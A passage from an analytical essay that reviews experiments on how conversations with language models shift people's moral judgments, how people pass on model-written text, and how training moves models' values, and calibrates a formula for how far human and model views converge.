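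The effects may have lasted longer in some studies than in others because of what the researchers tested. In both studies with lasting effects, people judged the same cases again and may have remembered their last answers. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions each time, so people had no earlier answers to repeat. A conversation might therefore have a lasting effect on how people judge the case discussed but only briefly change how they weigh considerations in other cases. The seller might still think a month later that the laptop should go to the uncle, without being any more loyal to relatives in general.

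A second experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* does show some spread to questions that participants had not discussed with the model. Participants rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination and legal prostitution. Talking to the duty-based model strengthened people's duty-based leaning, and people with a stronger duty-based leaning were less willing to support almost every policy. The estimated indirect effect was up to half a point on a seven-point scale. The consequence-based model had no detectable indirect effect. People rated the policies right after the conversations, so the experiment cannot show how long the spread lasts.

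Outside the laboratory, hearing from other advisers will also weaken the effect. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that a robot's advice moved people's choices about as well as a human's. But people often went back towards their first preference once they heard a different recommendation.

### Whether people pass it on

For a chain to continue, a person must also pass on some of what the model contributed. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's written advice with what the model said in that participant's conversation and with what the same model said to another participant about the same dilemma. The percentage of content words in the advice that the model had also used was 5 to 7 points higher for the participant's own conversation, and the advice was closer to it in meaning. The longest run of shared content words averaged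 fewer than two, so participants were rewording what the model said rather than copying it.

People can also pass on a model's words without changing their minds. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions. A model then wrote a paragraph for each opinion, which the participants could edit until it reflected their view. They changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor.

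The model sometimes worked from the participant's own paragraph or bullet points, and sometimes from only a rating between 0 and 100. When it had only the rating, the model supplied all the reasons for the participant's verdict, yet participants still edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs. If people post such text, readers and later models will learn the model's reasons as if they were the writer's. The w_H for text can therefore be close to 1 for reasons but low for verdicts.

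The next link, from participants to their readers, is harder to measure, and none of the experiments on attitudes described above gave participants' writing to new readers and tested whether those readers' views moved. If people gave each other's writing the same weight of 0.21 that they gave to the assistant, a friend who read only the participant's own later opinion would move about 4% of the way to the model's view. The friend would move much further after reading text that the model wrote.

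### How far training moves a model

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, during the training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The models learned first to reproduce example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from comparisons between answers (preference optimisation).

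Fine-tuning had the larger effect. In a set of examples taken from WildChat, about 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training on this set made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, has mostly supportive answers. Training on it made the same model 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer and hardly more likely to give a neutral one.

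The WildChat result gives a lower limit for w_A of 0.38 / 0.72, or 0.53, assuming that the answers on immigration were about as neutral as the rest. This is the weight if the model was never neutral before training and then moved 38 points towards 72%. If it was sometimes neutral already, the weight was higher. But GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat and people contributed only the questions, so this is the weight that one model gives to another.

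Human comparisons of answers had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues trained the models further on two widely used sets of comparisons and describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is a little too strong. One training method raised support for climate action by 27 points, though most changes were much smaller. They found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in tone or length. If both answers favour keeping a promise and the rater chooses the politer one, the model learns about politeness. The small shifts do not show that models resist human values, because the comparisons contained so little information about values.

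To test this, the researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides and marked the supportive one as preferred. The probability of a supportive answer on immigration rose by 53 points after training with direct preference optimisation and by 15 points with SimPO, but did not change with PPO. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and a heavier penalty works much like a stronger prior. So w_A is partly a setting that developers choose. The exaggeration that Liu and colleagues found in models trained on survey answers corresponds to a weight above 1.

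Training that includes human preferences can also move a model's answers further from people's. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave two versions of Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive, and compared their scores with those of 5,171 adults. The base version, trained only to predict text, scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on "interesting". The version that Meta had trained further, partly on human preferences, scored below the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". The questionnaire measures beliefs about the world rather than values.

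Developers' written principles can limit w_A too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model judges answers against a list of principles. On matters the list settles, the result depends on whoever wrote the list, and human ratings may have little influence. Kirgis expected this method to set Anthropic's models apart, and did find that models from the same company tended to have similar moral priorities, but could not tell which part of the training was responsible. We have no usable figure for how much the principles fix, because we lack a comparison between two copies of a model trained on the same human judgments but different principles.

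### A rough calibration

In the alternating formula, people end up having crossed this share of the distance from their own prior mean to the model's:

w_H (1 − w_A) / (1 − w_H w_A).

The table applies it to three of the estimates of w_H and three values of w_A. A w_A of 0 describes a model whose developer fixes its values, 0.5 is close to the lower limit from WildChat, and 0.9 describes a model trained on a large number of people's own judgments.

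| Basis for w_H | w_H | Model fixed (w_A = 0) | w_A = 0.5 | w_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on dilemmas | 0.13 | 13% | 7% | 1% |
| Survey after co-writing | 0.21 | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| Co-written text | 0.36 | 36% | 22% | 5% |
| Ten co-writing sessions, if they add up fully | 0.73 | 73% | 57% | 21% |

Suppose, as before, that people would favour keeping a promise 60% of the time and the model 20% of the time. With the survey estimate of w_H = 0.21, people end up favouring it 52% to 59% of the time, depending on w_A. If the shift faded as much as the duty-based leanings did over two weeks, w_H would fall to about 0.12, close to its value in the first row.

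The last row instead assumes that people count each new session as fresh evidence. A weight of 0.21 after one session implies a prior equivalent to about 3.8 sessions, so ten sessions would give a weight of 10 / 13.8, or 0.73. If the model's values were fixed, people would then favour keeping the promise only 31% of the time. A careful reader would not count ten answers from the same model as ten independent opinions, but people who use a chatbot every day might double-count as Navarro and colleagues' jurors did.

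The calculation also assumes that opinions come in degrees, that people learn only from the model and always start from the same prior, and that results on social media and a few dilemmas apply to values in general. It assumes that developers train each new model from the same original leaning, unlike in the earlier retraining example.

The formula needs a change when a model exaggerates what it learns. In Liu and colleagues' example, a model turns a 70% majority into 82%, which multiplies the majority's distance from an even split by 1.6. Suppose a model does this to every majority, up to a limit of 100%, and people on their own would favour keeping the promise 60% of the time. With a w_H of 0.21, people settle at 62% and the model at 69%. With a w_H of 0.73, the majority grows in every round until the model always favours keeping the promise and people do so 89% of the time. In both cases,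 only the original majority determined the direction of the shift, because the model had no view of its own.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the effects of separate conversations add up, and none of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use. A trial could do so by randomly assigning people to models with different leanings, then testing them on cases they had never discussed with a model. It would also need to record what they wrote to others during those months, since the next person or model would learn from that writing.
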